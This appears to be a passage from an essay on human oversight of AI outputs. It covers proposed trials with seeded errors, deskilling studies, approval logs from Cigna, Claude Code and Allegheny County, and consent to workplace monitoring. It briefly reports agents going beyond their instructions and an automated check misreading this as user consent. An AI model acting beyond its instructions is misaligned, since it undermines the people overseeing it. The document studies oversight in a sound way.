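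An insurer would randomly divide its claims nurses into two groups. The first would work as before, sending override forms to their line manager and getting no credit towards the daily quota for the time spent on them. In the second, the forms would go to a doctor with no say in anyone's appraisal, the time spent on them would count towards the quota, and managers would not see individual override rates. Both groups would have the same pay, files and AI system.

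Over about five months, the researchers would add about one seeded error a week to each nurse's files. Each would be a file for an invented patient whom the system wrongly recommended refusing, so nobody's care would depend on the nurse's answer. Nurses would know that such files existed but not which ones they were. In a random half of these files, the screen would also show the page that contradicted the recommendation.

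That page would let the researchers separate the two kinds of dependence. If nurses in both groups caught the error when they saw the page and missed it when they did not, the main problem would be reliance on the system's summary. If nurses in the first group approved the denial despite seeing the page, while the protected nurses refused it, the main problem would be what the first group stood to lose by refusing. The researchers would also have to include sound recommendations, because a nurse who refused everything would catch every error.

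The trial would not have to be large. If nurses working as before catch 20% of the seeded errors and protected nurses catch 35%, about 70 nurses with 20 errors each would give the researchers a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. That figure includes a moderate allowance for some nurses being more careful than others. The researchers would need more nurses to learn whether protection helps more when the page is visible. They would also need more if they assigned whole teams instead of individuals, which might be wise because nurses talk to one another, and the Gujarat auditors seem to have carried their new caution over to plants under the old rules.

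The Gujarat results also suggest that protecting checkers may not be enough unless someone rechecks their work. A larger trial could therefore add random rechecks of both approvals and overrides for half of each group, to test whether protection and rechecking work better together.

Finding an organization willing to host the experiment would be harder. An insurer has little to gain from evidence that its nurses approve denials they can see are wrong, and patients' lawyers would ask for the results. In Gujarat, the regulator was a partner in the trial and could impose new rules on plants that preferred the old ones.

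## Studies of lost skill among people who rely on AI

Protecting a reviewer from her manager does little good if she can no longer tell whether an output is correct. Suppose a developer who used to write payment software now approves what an AI agent writes. In the first year she only loses practice, but by the third she reads code more slowly and misses mistakes she would once have caught. Meanwhile, her employer has planned its releases around the agent's speed, so even when she suspects a mistake, she has neither the time nor the fluency to write the code herself. Although nobody has threatened her, she can only approve the code or send it back to the agent.

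A new graduate on a developer's team could depend on AI as much as she does without ever having had the skill she lost. She might recover it with practice, and until then she may at least sense that something is wrong, but somebody would have to teach the graduate. Researchers have to measure a skill before and after people start relying on AI to show that they lost it. Showing that people never acquired it requires a comparison group that learned without AI.

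### Doctors who worked with and without AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The system came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the researchers could compare unassisted examinations from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after.

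Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%) before the AI system arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average, so if the system caused the decline, it weakened a skill they already had.

A before-and-after comparison can mislead because other things can change at the same time. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The four centres used the free capacity to take patients off their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors were therefore busier and may have been seeing different patients. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck. The doctors knew when the system was off, which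 may have affected how they worked.

Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the fall in detection remained. But they could not adjust for everything, and they had no comparison with centres that did not use AI over the same winter. The trial randomly allocated AI days and ordinary days, but not which doctors would start using AI. Even with the system switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, no better than before it was introduced. Either a change in patients or a general decline in doctors' attentiveness would explain this, because each would lower detection on both kinds of day.

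*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI. Two other colonoscopy studies found no decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of AI use. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they had the system and 27.2% after they stopped using it. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the system, then fell to 36.3% without it, which was not clearly different from their original rate. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a three-year study at one centre in Japan, also found no decline in doctors'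 performance in examinations without AI.

These studies have their own weaknesses. The Norwegian study's margin of error is wide enough to include a fall of about five percentage points among the experienced doctors, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Doctors also gain experience over two or three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after taking the system away, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. They suggest that any loss may be temporary. If so, the Polish doctors may have become less watchful without losing any underlying ability. This would reassure a hospital whose system breaks down for a month more than an organisation that relies on approvals, because the organisation's reviewers use the system every day.

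### Developers who did not learn

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people learning something new. They gave 52 developers two short tasks that required Trio, a code library none of them had used. A randomly chosen half could ask an AI assistant for help, including complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

Developers who had used the assistant scored 50% on average, while the others scored 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The gap was widest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without the assistant ran into more errors, typically three, compared with one, and had to resolve them on their own. The assistant did not make people significantly faster.

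They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the assisted developers by how they had used AI.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
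| Began with questions, then handed over the writing | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

People in the first three rows learned about as much as those without AI, or more. The groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. Still, the two people in the first row and the four in the fourth all let the assistant write their code, so an approval log would not have shown the difference between them.

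The experiment lasted about an hour and covered a single tool. It found that people failed to learn a skill, but it can't show whether experienced developers lose skills they already have.

Larger trials with simpler tasks found a similar pattern. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) asked people to solve fraction problems, gave some of them an AI assistant that already had the answers, and then took it away without warning. In the second experiment, with 585 people, those who had used the assistant solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for those who had worked alone. People who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. The first experiment found a wider gap, but its AI group probably kept more weak participants, because they could use the assistant's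 answers to pass the entry requirement.

Some studies have found that using AI improved people's skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes of 211 people, in which those who had an AI assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on later unaided tests. Most of the gain lasted at least a week. It was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. In medicine, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors. A system that marks growths trainees have just overlooked may teach them where to look.

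Overall, people seem to learn when they use AI to understand the work, and to learn little when they use it to get the work done. None of these trials randomly assigned people to one way of using AI, so it is plausible but not demonstrated that how they used it caused the difference.

Organisations may not notice that people have lost skill if they judge them by their results with the system. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study using logic puzzles, people's performance with AI overstated how well they did afterwards without it. An insurer that judged its nurses only by how many files they completed with the system would similarly overestimate their ability to catch its mistakes.

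### What engineers say about supervising AI

At the leading AI labs, AI systems now write most of the code, and engineers mainly direct the systems and review their work. The change has also reached other companies. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) cites a study that followed professional developers over time, in which 82% said they were spending less time writing code.

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Its report describes a "paradox of supervision", in which supervising the company's AI model, Claude, takes the same coding skills that people may lose by relying on it. One engineer worried less about working without Claude than about no longer being able to use it safely. Another recalled that Claude had proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", which only an experienced person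 would have recognised as a problem. A senior engineer who had learned to program before AI said they would have been more worried earlier in their career.

Others disagreed. One said that testing ideas faster had helped them learn. Another said they had lost skills they no longer needed, but expected to regain them if necessary. Some deliberately solved problems without Claude to stay in practice. The answers were not anonymous, people with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond, and Claude has improved a lot since then. The survey relied on engineers' impressions and did not test whether they could still find errors.

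In a newer survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) questioned 203 users of coding agents at many companies in August and September 2026. Of these, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce, 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible, and 59% found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they had not written. Most (83%) said agents reduced their workload, and half of all respondents both said this and rated at least five of ten supervision tasks as very or extremely demanding. Wu and colleagues recruited volunteers online, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

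These complaints are partly about the volume of code and partly about understanding it. More training might help developers understand it, but would not give them time to read all of it.

### When there is no time to refuse

Managers can make developers depend on an agent by planning their work around its speed, as with the claims nurse's quota. Suppose six developers used to write 30 changes a week by hand, and each change took one person a full day. The company buys an agent, keeps two of the developers and still expects 30 changes a week. Each developer now has 15 changes to approve in a 40-hour week.

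If a reviewer spends two hours checking each of the 15 changes, she has ten hours left, enough to rewrite one change by hand and start on a second. If four of the changes are wrong and the agent cannot correct them, she must either miss her target or approve changes she knows are wrong. Checking less carefully would give her more time to rewrite, but she would find fewer of the errors.

Like the nurse, she has lost no skill. Refusing a change can still leave her with a lot of work, because four colleagues who could have shared the rewriting have gone. She can often avoid rewriting it herself by sending it back to the agent, which may well get it right the second time, but she then has to check the new version and still depends on the agent for the correction.

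A doctor in the colonoscopy studies who distrusted the system could ignore the marks on the screen and finish the examination in about the usual time. Employers could give other reviewers similar freedom by working out how many outputs the reviewers could redo by hand in a week, and keeping enough staff to cover a week in which the system does badly. The extra staff would use up some of the savings that led employers to buy the system.

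### Whether reviewers need the same skills

One reply is that reviewers do not need the skills of the people who used to do the work. An editor can find a hole in a plot without being able to write the novel. Some of Anthropic's engineers compared the change to earlier ones in programming, such as when programmers stopped managing a computer's memory by hand. Most no longer know how, because modern programming languages do it for them.

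But programmers could safely forget this because the software that took over is reliable enough to work without anyone approving each thing it does. Employers, however, ask people to approve an agent's code because the code is sometimes wrong.

Shen and Tamkin's quiz tests the reply more directly because it left out questions about writing code. It covered reading code, debugging and concepts, all of which a reviewer needs, and the developers with AI still did worse. But the five who had the assistant write code and explain it scored at least as well on average as people without AI. So reviewers may not have to write code themselves, but they seem to need time to work out how it works, and a quota can take that time away.

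People can also check some things by their results. The man who used an agent to build his chess club's website can't read the code, but he can open the site and see whether the fixtures are right. He can't tell from looking at it whether it exposes the members' phone numbers to strangers.

### AI tools that help with checking

Another reply is that AI can help people check AI. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026) notes that developers can ask an AI tool to criticise or test code, though this may also let them avoid understanding the code. In Wu and colleagues' survey, only 12% of developers used another AI tool to review an agent's code, and 38% relied on automated tests.

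*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can replace human reviewers. Part of its evidence is SWE-bench, a test in which AI systems fix real problems in published software. Early systems solved less than 2% of the problems, and the best solved more than 70% by late 2025. This is good evidence that agents can repair code, and they have improved since. But the results do not establish whether an AI reviewer will notice the mistakes of a similar system.

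Suppose an agent makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 changes, and a second AI system normally catches 80% of mistakes. At that rate, it would miss ten. But if half the agent's mistakes come from misunderstandings that the second system shares, and it catches none of those, it would miss 30. A test seeded with the kinds of errors people make would still show a catch rate of 80%. This invented example shows why testers should include mistakes that the agent has actually made.

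A checking tool is independent to the extent that it can catch the first system's errors, whatever caused them. Using another company's model may help, although models trained on similar material can share misunderstandings. What the tool looks at probably matters more. For example, a shop might allow refunds for 30 days after delivery, but an agent writes code that counts from the order date. If the agent also writes the tests, they will probably count from the order date too, and the code will pass. A person or second system that writes tests from the shop's original rule, without seeing the agent's code, is much more likely to find the mistake.

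The same applies to the nurse who approved the stroke patient's denial. A second AI system could not have detected his falls from the half-page summary alone, but if it had searched the full file for anything that contradicted the recommendation, it might have shown her the physiotherapist's note in seconds.

She could then have read the note and judged for herself whether it mattered. If the second system had reported only that the denial looked correct, she would have had no more basis for judging it than before.

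## What approval records from working systems show

When a regulator or a customer asks whether people check an AI system's output, the organisation usually answers with its logs, which record who approved what and sometimes how long it took. Logs from four systems, in health insurance, job centres, child protection and software, show how much we can learn from such records.

### Denials signed in batches

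In 2021, a blood test confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a vitamin D deficiency. His insurer, Cigna, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". A Cigna medical director, a doctor employed to review claims, had signed the denial letter. ProPublica investigated the case with The Capitol Forum in 2023 and found internal records showing that the same director had denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

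Cigna's PXDX system compares the diagnosis on each claim with a list of the tests and procedures the company accepts for it. If they do not match, the system marks the claim for denial. Medical directors then sign the denials in batches. PXDX is a simple matching rule, not a learned model, but the approval step is the same as for an AI system. Former employees told ProPublica that the directors saw no patient records, and one said it took about ten seconds to sign 50 denials. According to company documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

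Van Terheyden's medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. If she had done nothing else for eight hours on each of the 41 weekdays, she would have had less than ten seconds per claim, which is too little time to open a medical record and compare it with a coverage policy.

An approval time too short for anyone to have read the case is strong evidence that nobody checked it, even when we don't know whether the decision was right. A long approval time is much weaker evidence that somebody did, because the reviewer may have left the file open while she answered the phone. A short time isn't always suspicious, though. A developer needs only a second to read a command that lists the files in a folder, but a claims nurse who approves a 240-page file in six minutes has averaged 1.5 seconds a page.

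The timings do not show how many of Cigna's denials were wrong. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because he had no previously documented deficiency. An outside doctor then found that the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid. But journalists chose this case, so it cannot be used to estimate the error rate. Appeals in general would not help much either, because Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PXDX denial, and those who do may have unusually strong cases or unusual patience.

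Cigna told ProPublica that it had created the system to pay for routine screenings faster and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. The company later attacked the reporting again, according to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*.

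Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared PXDX cases. ProPublica does not report whether slow directors lost pay or standing, or what would have happened to a director who took a claim out of a batch to read it. The records are good evidence that the directors did not check the claims, but they do not show that the directors failed to check because they depended on Cigna for their jobs. Cigna may not have needed to pressure anyone, because it had designed a process that gave the directors nothing to read.

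### What a 97% approval rate leaves open

When Anthropic replaced permission requests in Claude Code, its coding tool, with an automated check by default, it reported that users approve 97% of these requests. Its earlier figure was 93%. Anthropic suspects that many users click without reading. That may well be true, but the approval rate alone doesn't establish it, because careful reviewers of an accurate system could approve as many requests as careless reviewers of a poor one.

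An approval rate is more useful if someone has measured the system's error rate separately. Suppose an audit finds that 10% of a system's outputs are wrong, and the reviewer refuses 3% of all outputs. Even if all her refusals are right, she catches only 30% of the errors.

Approval rates also depend on what people are asked to approve. Claude Code sometimes presents a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans. They may reject plans more often than commands partly because rejecting a bad plan probably saves them time, while rejecting a single command interrupts a task already under way. A plan in ordinary language is also easier to judge than a command.

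The 97% approval rate covers only the requests that users saw. By June 2026, nearly half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let it run certain commands without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off. Users who approve everything in advance check the least, but the approval rate doesn't include them.

A higher acceptance rate can accompany worse work, so it is not reliable evidence of quality. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers used coding agents from several companies. Developers kept 65% of the agent's lines when it wrote virtually all the code, and 56% when they shared the writing with it. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher figure could reflect either better output or less scrutiny. But an automated scanner found about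 three times as many new security weaknesses per line in the code that agents had written almost alone. The sessions may have involved different kinds of projects, so the comparison does not prove that careless acceptance caused the weaknesses.

### Refusals that leave no trace

People also correct AI systems in ways that an approval log does not capture. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that new users of Claude Code let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often while it was working, in about 9% of turns (the work that follows one instruction), compared with 5% for new users.

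Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring, which is plausible but not certain. Its own model classified 32% of interruptions as supplying missing technical context or a correction, and 17% as responses to Claude being slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions may also have worked differently from the start. Interrupting an agent cannot replace refusing permission for an action that cannot be undone, because the agent may already have deleted files by the time someone interrupts it.

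Developers in Baumann and colleagues' data interrupted agents in 4.5% of turns, but they pushed back in another 45.7% by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something had failed. Although an AI model did the classifying and the developers had volunteered to share their sessions, the figures suggest that people who approve a command without scrutiny may still examine what it produced. Neither source reports how refusing a command affected these users. Refusing causes at least a short delay, which matters more to an employee with a deadline than to a hobbyist.

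In Poland, staff had a clearer reason to keep their disagreement out of the records. Between 2014 and 2019, job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. A member of staff interviewed each person and entered the answers on a computer. One question, about the main obstacle to returning to work, had 22 permitted answers. According to HIIG, a Berlin research institute, the algorithm put 2% of people in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third, which excluded them from most training and job programmes.

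Staff could override the result but were reluctant to. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, used interviews, documents and statistics to study why. The staff were critical of the algorithm, so their reluctance did not mean that they agreed with it. They also worked around it without openly correcting it. For example, someone who expected the algorithm to shut a client out of a training course could choose another of the 22 answers. The log would then show an unchanged computed category, although a person had in effect decided it.

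The number of overrides therefore understated how often staff intervened. If staff had corrected the algorithm openly, the ministry in charge could have used those corrections to find out where it went wrong. The workarounds also put clients at risk, since nobody could tell whether a particular one was good judgement or favouritism. Outsiders could not easily check the categories either. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* (2020), by the same two researchers, describes how the ministry repeatedly refused to give researchers, activists or the public the scoring rules.

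Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska attribute the reluctance partly to policy and to the organisation of the job centres, including electronic surveillance, local managers and working conditions. They do not quantify the consequences of an override for the person who made it. Staff were busy. The OECD reports that each career counsellor in a Polish job centre was responsible for an average of 863 clients in 2014, which leaves about two hours a year for each client. Other staff may have conducted the profiling interviews, but they worked in the same offices.

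### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

The best evidence from a working system comes from a technical fault. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers on a child-welfare hotline decide whether to "screen in" a report of neglect or abuse, meaning send someone to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has given most reports a risk score from 1 to 20, based on public records about the family. If it predicts a high enough risk that the child will be taken into care, it labels the report a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

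For more than a year, the tool miscalculated some of the information it used, often by treating an entry in the records as zero. Some scores were too low or too high as a result, and nobody had told the workers. The fault had in effect planted errors in real work. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the decisions.

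The workers noticed many of the scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, but only around 30% of the others. Among the families who were visited, more than half of the first group went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the second, which supports the workers' judgement. Workers were about equally likely to screen in a report that should have had the mandatory label, however low its displayed score was.

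Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They screened in for investigation 66% of all reports with the mandatory label and 57% of those that had it by mistake. By the odds calculation used earlier for the invented reviewers, a decision to investigate lowered the odds that the label was mistaken by only about a seventh, or slightly more. Some of the mistakenly labeled reports may still have warranted a visit because the call itself was alarming, so the 57% is not an error rate.

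These workers had advantages over the claims nurse. They had heard the call, they could look up the records used to calculate the score, and they had learned to do the job before the tool was introduced. The tool also gave them no explanation that might have discouraged them from checking for themselves. De-Arteaga and colleagues believe these conditions helped, but they could not test each one separately, and they wonder whether staff hired later would do as well.

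Workers refused the mandatory label on about a third of the labelled reports, even though refusing required an extra conversation with a supervisor. The study does not record how long these conversations took, how often supervisors objected, or whether refusals counted against anyone at an appraisal. It therefore shows that people can correct a system when refusing takes modest extra effort, but not that they would if their jobs were at risk.

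### Seeding errors on purpose

Other organisations can test their approval process without waiting for a fault. To test the permission requests in Claude Code, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were taking part in a coding study. During each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the commands shown early in a session, but about 5% of those shown after 50 or more other requests.

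Anthropic published these results to justify replacing human approval with its own automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in an artificial environment and had no files of their own to lose, so developers might be more careful with their own projects. Anthropic does not say how it paid the testers or whether refusing commands slowed them down. But the decline during a session is hard to dismiss, and an overall approval rate of 97% would hide a change like this.

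The testers would also have added little to the automated check, because they mostly caught commands that it would have blocked anyway. The check missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of those. Requiring both to approve would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

An employer with fewer reviewers will have less precise results. Suppose the insurer seeds one wrong recommendation a day among a nurse's files for 60 working days, and she refuses 12 of them. Her catch rate is 20%, but because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true catch rates that fit the result, runs from about 12% to 32%. The insurer can safely conclude that she catches fewer than half of such errors. Catching 17 of the next 60 would not be enough to show that she had improved. To measure her catch rate to within about five percentage points, the insurer would need about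 250 seeded errors, which would take about a year at this pace. Testing several nurses at once would be faster, but it would measure the team's catch rate rather than hers.

The seeded errors must also resemble real ones. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the planted commands, but in an earlier test Anthropic described, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses the company examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A planted command that is dangerous in any context cannot test for that mistake. Similarly, a file with the wrong patient's name on it would be a poor test of whether the nurse notices that a summary leaves out two falls.

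Reviewers who know about the seeded errors may read more carefully. This is welcome if the seeding continues, but a week-long audit would then give a misleading picture of how they usually work. They may also learn to recognise the planted files, for instance because an invented patient has no earlier claims, and read only those. Or they may refuse more files overall. Keeping the programme secret would avoid these problems, but staff would probably resent it when they found out. Telling them that such files exist, as in the trial proposed earlier, is a reasonable compromise.

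### Second opinions and unequal refusal costs

Seeded errors test reviewers only on mistakes that somebody thought of, but a blind second review can find others. The insurer would draw a random sample of real recommendations, both approved and refused, and give the full files to a second nurse who sees neither the system's recommendation nor the first nurse's decision. The second Cigna doctor who looked at van Terheyden's claim did not provide this kind of check, because he was considering an appeal against a denial his own employer had already issued.

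The second nurse can be wrong too. Suppose she disagrees with 15 of 100 approved denials. If two careful nurses working without the system would disagree about eight files in 100 anyway, only the excess of about seven suggests a problem with the recommendations or the first review. A doctor could then examine all 15 to decide who was right. The second nurse's review is slow, since each file takes about 20 minutes to read properly, but she could read 100 files in less than a week. She should also report to someone other than the manager who sets the quota.

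Neither test shows why reviewers miss errors. Finding out whether the difficulty of refusing is responsible requires comparing reviewers or cases for which that difficulty differs. A randomised trial like the one proposed earlier for claims nurses would be best, but existing records sometimes allow a rough version. In Allegheny County, a predicted care risk of 18 triggered the mandatory label, while 17 did not. Families on either side of that line should be much alike, but a worker who decided against an investigation needed a supervisor's approval only for those above it. A sudden jump in investigations at 18 would suggest that the extra step changed decisions, although the label itself might also have alarmed workers, and the jump would measure both effects together.

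An organisation that wants its records to look better might instead require reviewers to override a minimum share of recommendations, but reviewers can easily game such a quota. With a 5% quota, the claims nurse would have to override four of her 80 files a day. Because the override form takes her ten minutes, she would choose the four that were easiest to write up, whether or not the system was wrong about them, and have even less time to read the rest. Her log would still show a healthy override rate. If the insurer wants her to refuse bad recommendations, it would do better to shorten the form.

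## Workers asked to consent to monitoring

Testing reviewers in these ways requires monitoring them. To measure how well its nurses check files, an insurer has to record how long each file stays open, which pages a nurse looks at and which seeded errors she misses. If she signed a form agreeing to this, her signature would be consent in the strict sense, unlike her approvals. European regulators have been asking since at least 2001 whether such consent is valid when an employer requests it.

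### When an employee's consent counts

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, an organisation needs one of six legal grounds for using someone's personal data. One is consent, which must be free, specific, informed and unambiguous, and which people must be able to withdraw. According to recital 43, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, consent should not count where there is a "clear imbalance" between the two sides. Regulators apply the same reasoning to employers, although the recital's only example is public authorities.

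The Article 29 Working Party, which advised the EU on data protection until 2018, wrote in a 2017 opinion that employees are "almost never in a position to freely give, refuse or revoke consent". It made an exception for cases where neither answer has any consequences. Its successor, the European Data Protection Board, kept this position, and its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) give an example of the exception. Before a film crew comes to an office, the employer asks the people who sit there whether they mind appearing in the background. Anyone who does gets an equivalent desk elsewhere until the crew leaves.

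The board also counts an employee's fear of consequences, so an employer can fail the test without threatening anyone. Philosophical accounts of coercion that look for a threat have trouble with such cases, where the manager says nothing. The employer must also prove that employees could refuse, so employees don't have to prove they were pressured.

In the same guidelines, the EDPB does not accept that customers have a real choice just because a company tells them to go to a competitor if they dislike the terms. Their freedom would then depend on what other firms offer. The board was writing about services, but the same reasoning would apply to an employer who says that unhappy staff can work somewhere else.

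### Three ways to have no choice

In 2019, the Greek data protection authority fined a PwC company in Athens €150,000 after a complaint that employees had to consent to the company's use of their data, according to the Hellenic Data Protection Authority's *Summary of Hellenic DPA's Decision No 26/2019* (2019). The case concerned personnel data in general, not monitoring. A trade union of accountants made the complaint, according to Mondaq, which may have spared any single employee from having to do so. The company needed the data to carry out employment contracts, comply with the law and run its business, so it could hardly have stopped using it if somebody refused. Asking for consent anyway gave staff a "false impression" of the legal ground the company was relying on.

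The company had also asked staff to sign a statement that the data it held about them was relevant and appropriate. The authority objected that this shifted the company's duty to comply onto its employees. The insurer in the earlier example did something similar when it answered the stroke patient's daughter by citing the nurse's click.

PwC Greece replied that, according to the decision itself, it had never forced anyone to consent or monitored its staff's communications. The reply does not conflict with the authority's reasoning, which did not depend on force.

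Staff at Serco Leisure, which runs leisure centres in the UK, had an alternative to biometric scans, but nobody told them about it. The company used facial recognition at 38 sites to record when staff arrived and left, and also used fingerprint scans at two of them. In February 2024 the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO (2024), ordered Serco and the trusts it worked with to stop the scans and destroy the data within three months. It found that Serco had presented the scans as a requirement for getting paid, and that staff were unlikely to feel able to say no.

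According to the law firm DLA Piper, Serco justified the scans by citing its employment contracts and its interest in accurate records, since some staff had misused the sign-in sheets and ID cards. It did not rely on consent. The regulator still considered whether employees could have avoided the scans, and found that Serco had not mentioned the alternatives even when one of them complained.

Serco's scanners had been in use since 2017 and had covered 2,283 people. TLT's *Biometric data and the impact of the ICO's latest enforcement notice* reports that the regulator received only one complaint about them, and that it opened its investigation because one of its own employees saw the technology at a leisure centre. The low number of complaints is weak evidence that staff agreed to the scans, because people who think their pay depends on a scan have good reason to keep quiet. A low override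 rate among nurses who fear their manager is weak evidence of agreement for a similar reason.

In March 2021, Amazon's delivery drivers in the United States received a form labelled as consent to biometric monitoring. They knew they would lose their jobs if they did not sign by the end of the week, according to Common Dreams (2021), which relayed an investigation by Motherboard. It reported that about 75,000 drivers worked for some 800 contractors. The form allowed Amazon to photograph drivers to confirm their identity, and to create and store biometric information from the photographs, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon mandating drivers sign 'biometric consent' form or lose jobs*. The cameras also alerted drivers to behaviour such as distraction.

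IAPP's *Amazon requires drivers to sign 'biometric consent' form* (2021) reports that Amazon said the cameras would improve safety and delivery quality, and that some drivers quit over privacy. Amazon may well have been right about safety, since a camera that warns a driver looking at a phone could save a pedestrian. But that is an argument for requiring the camera whether or not the driver agrees. The EFF, a digital rights group, criticised the form as a "take it or leave" demand.

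American law can be more accepting of consent forms that workers have to sign. Illinois has one of the country's strictest laws on biometric data, which requires companies to get a written release before collecting any. But the law expressly accepts a release that an employee signs as a condition of employment. In the EU, that condition would normally make the consent invalid.

### Recording staff to train AI

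In April 2026, Meta told its US employees that it would record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and take occasional snapshots of their screens. It wanted the data to train AI agents to use computers as people do. When an employee asked about opting out, the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, answered, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop" (Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*). Meta said it would not use the data in performance reviews. In the same week, it confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce.

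Meta did not ask its staff for consent, so nobody could later say they had agreed. In that respect it was more candid than PwC or Amazon. Meta did not introduce the monitoring programme for its staff in Europe. Carolan (2026) writes in *Meta's Worker Surveillance Tests EU Rules on AI and Labor* that privacy law there does not permit it.

Staff objected that the software could capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and more than 1,800 of them signed a petition to scrap it. In June, Meta let people pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. According to People Matters, it also planned to fully exempt certain groups on request, including remote workers with slow connections and people who handle sensitive material. It then suspended the programme after an engineer discovered that people across the company could access the recordings, including private conversations.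 Meta said it had no indication that employees had accessed any data improperly. The programme was still suspended in September, and Meta had indicated that taking part would be optional if it returned (Business Standard, *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*, 2026).

In a memo quoted by Platformer, Bosworth wrote that he expected agents to eventually do most of the work, while employees guided them, checked their output and improved them. The staff were therefore supplying material for systems that might replace some of them and whose work others would later have to approve.

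### Was there an alternative, and what did it cost?

The cases differ in law and in seriousness, but the same questions apply to all of them.

| Case | Was there an alternative? | Did the organisation offer it openly? | What did choosing it cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film crew (the EDPB's example) | Yes, an equivalent desk | Yes | Nothing |
| PwC Greece | No, because the company needed the data anyway | It implied a choice that staff did not have | No alternative to choose |
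| Serco Leisure | Yes, other ways of signing in | No, not even after a complaint | Staff had reason to fear for their pay |
| Amazon drivers | Only leaving | Yes | The job |
| Meta, April 2026 | No | Meta said there was none | No alternative to choose |
| Meta, June 2026 | A 30-minute pause, or an exemption for some | Yes | Not known |

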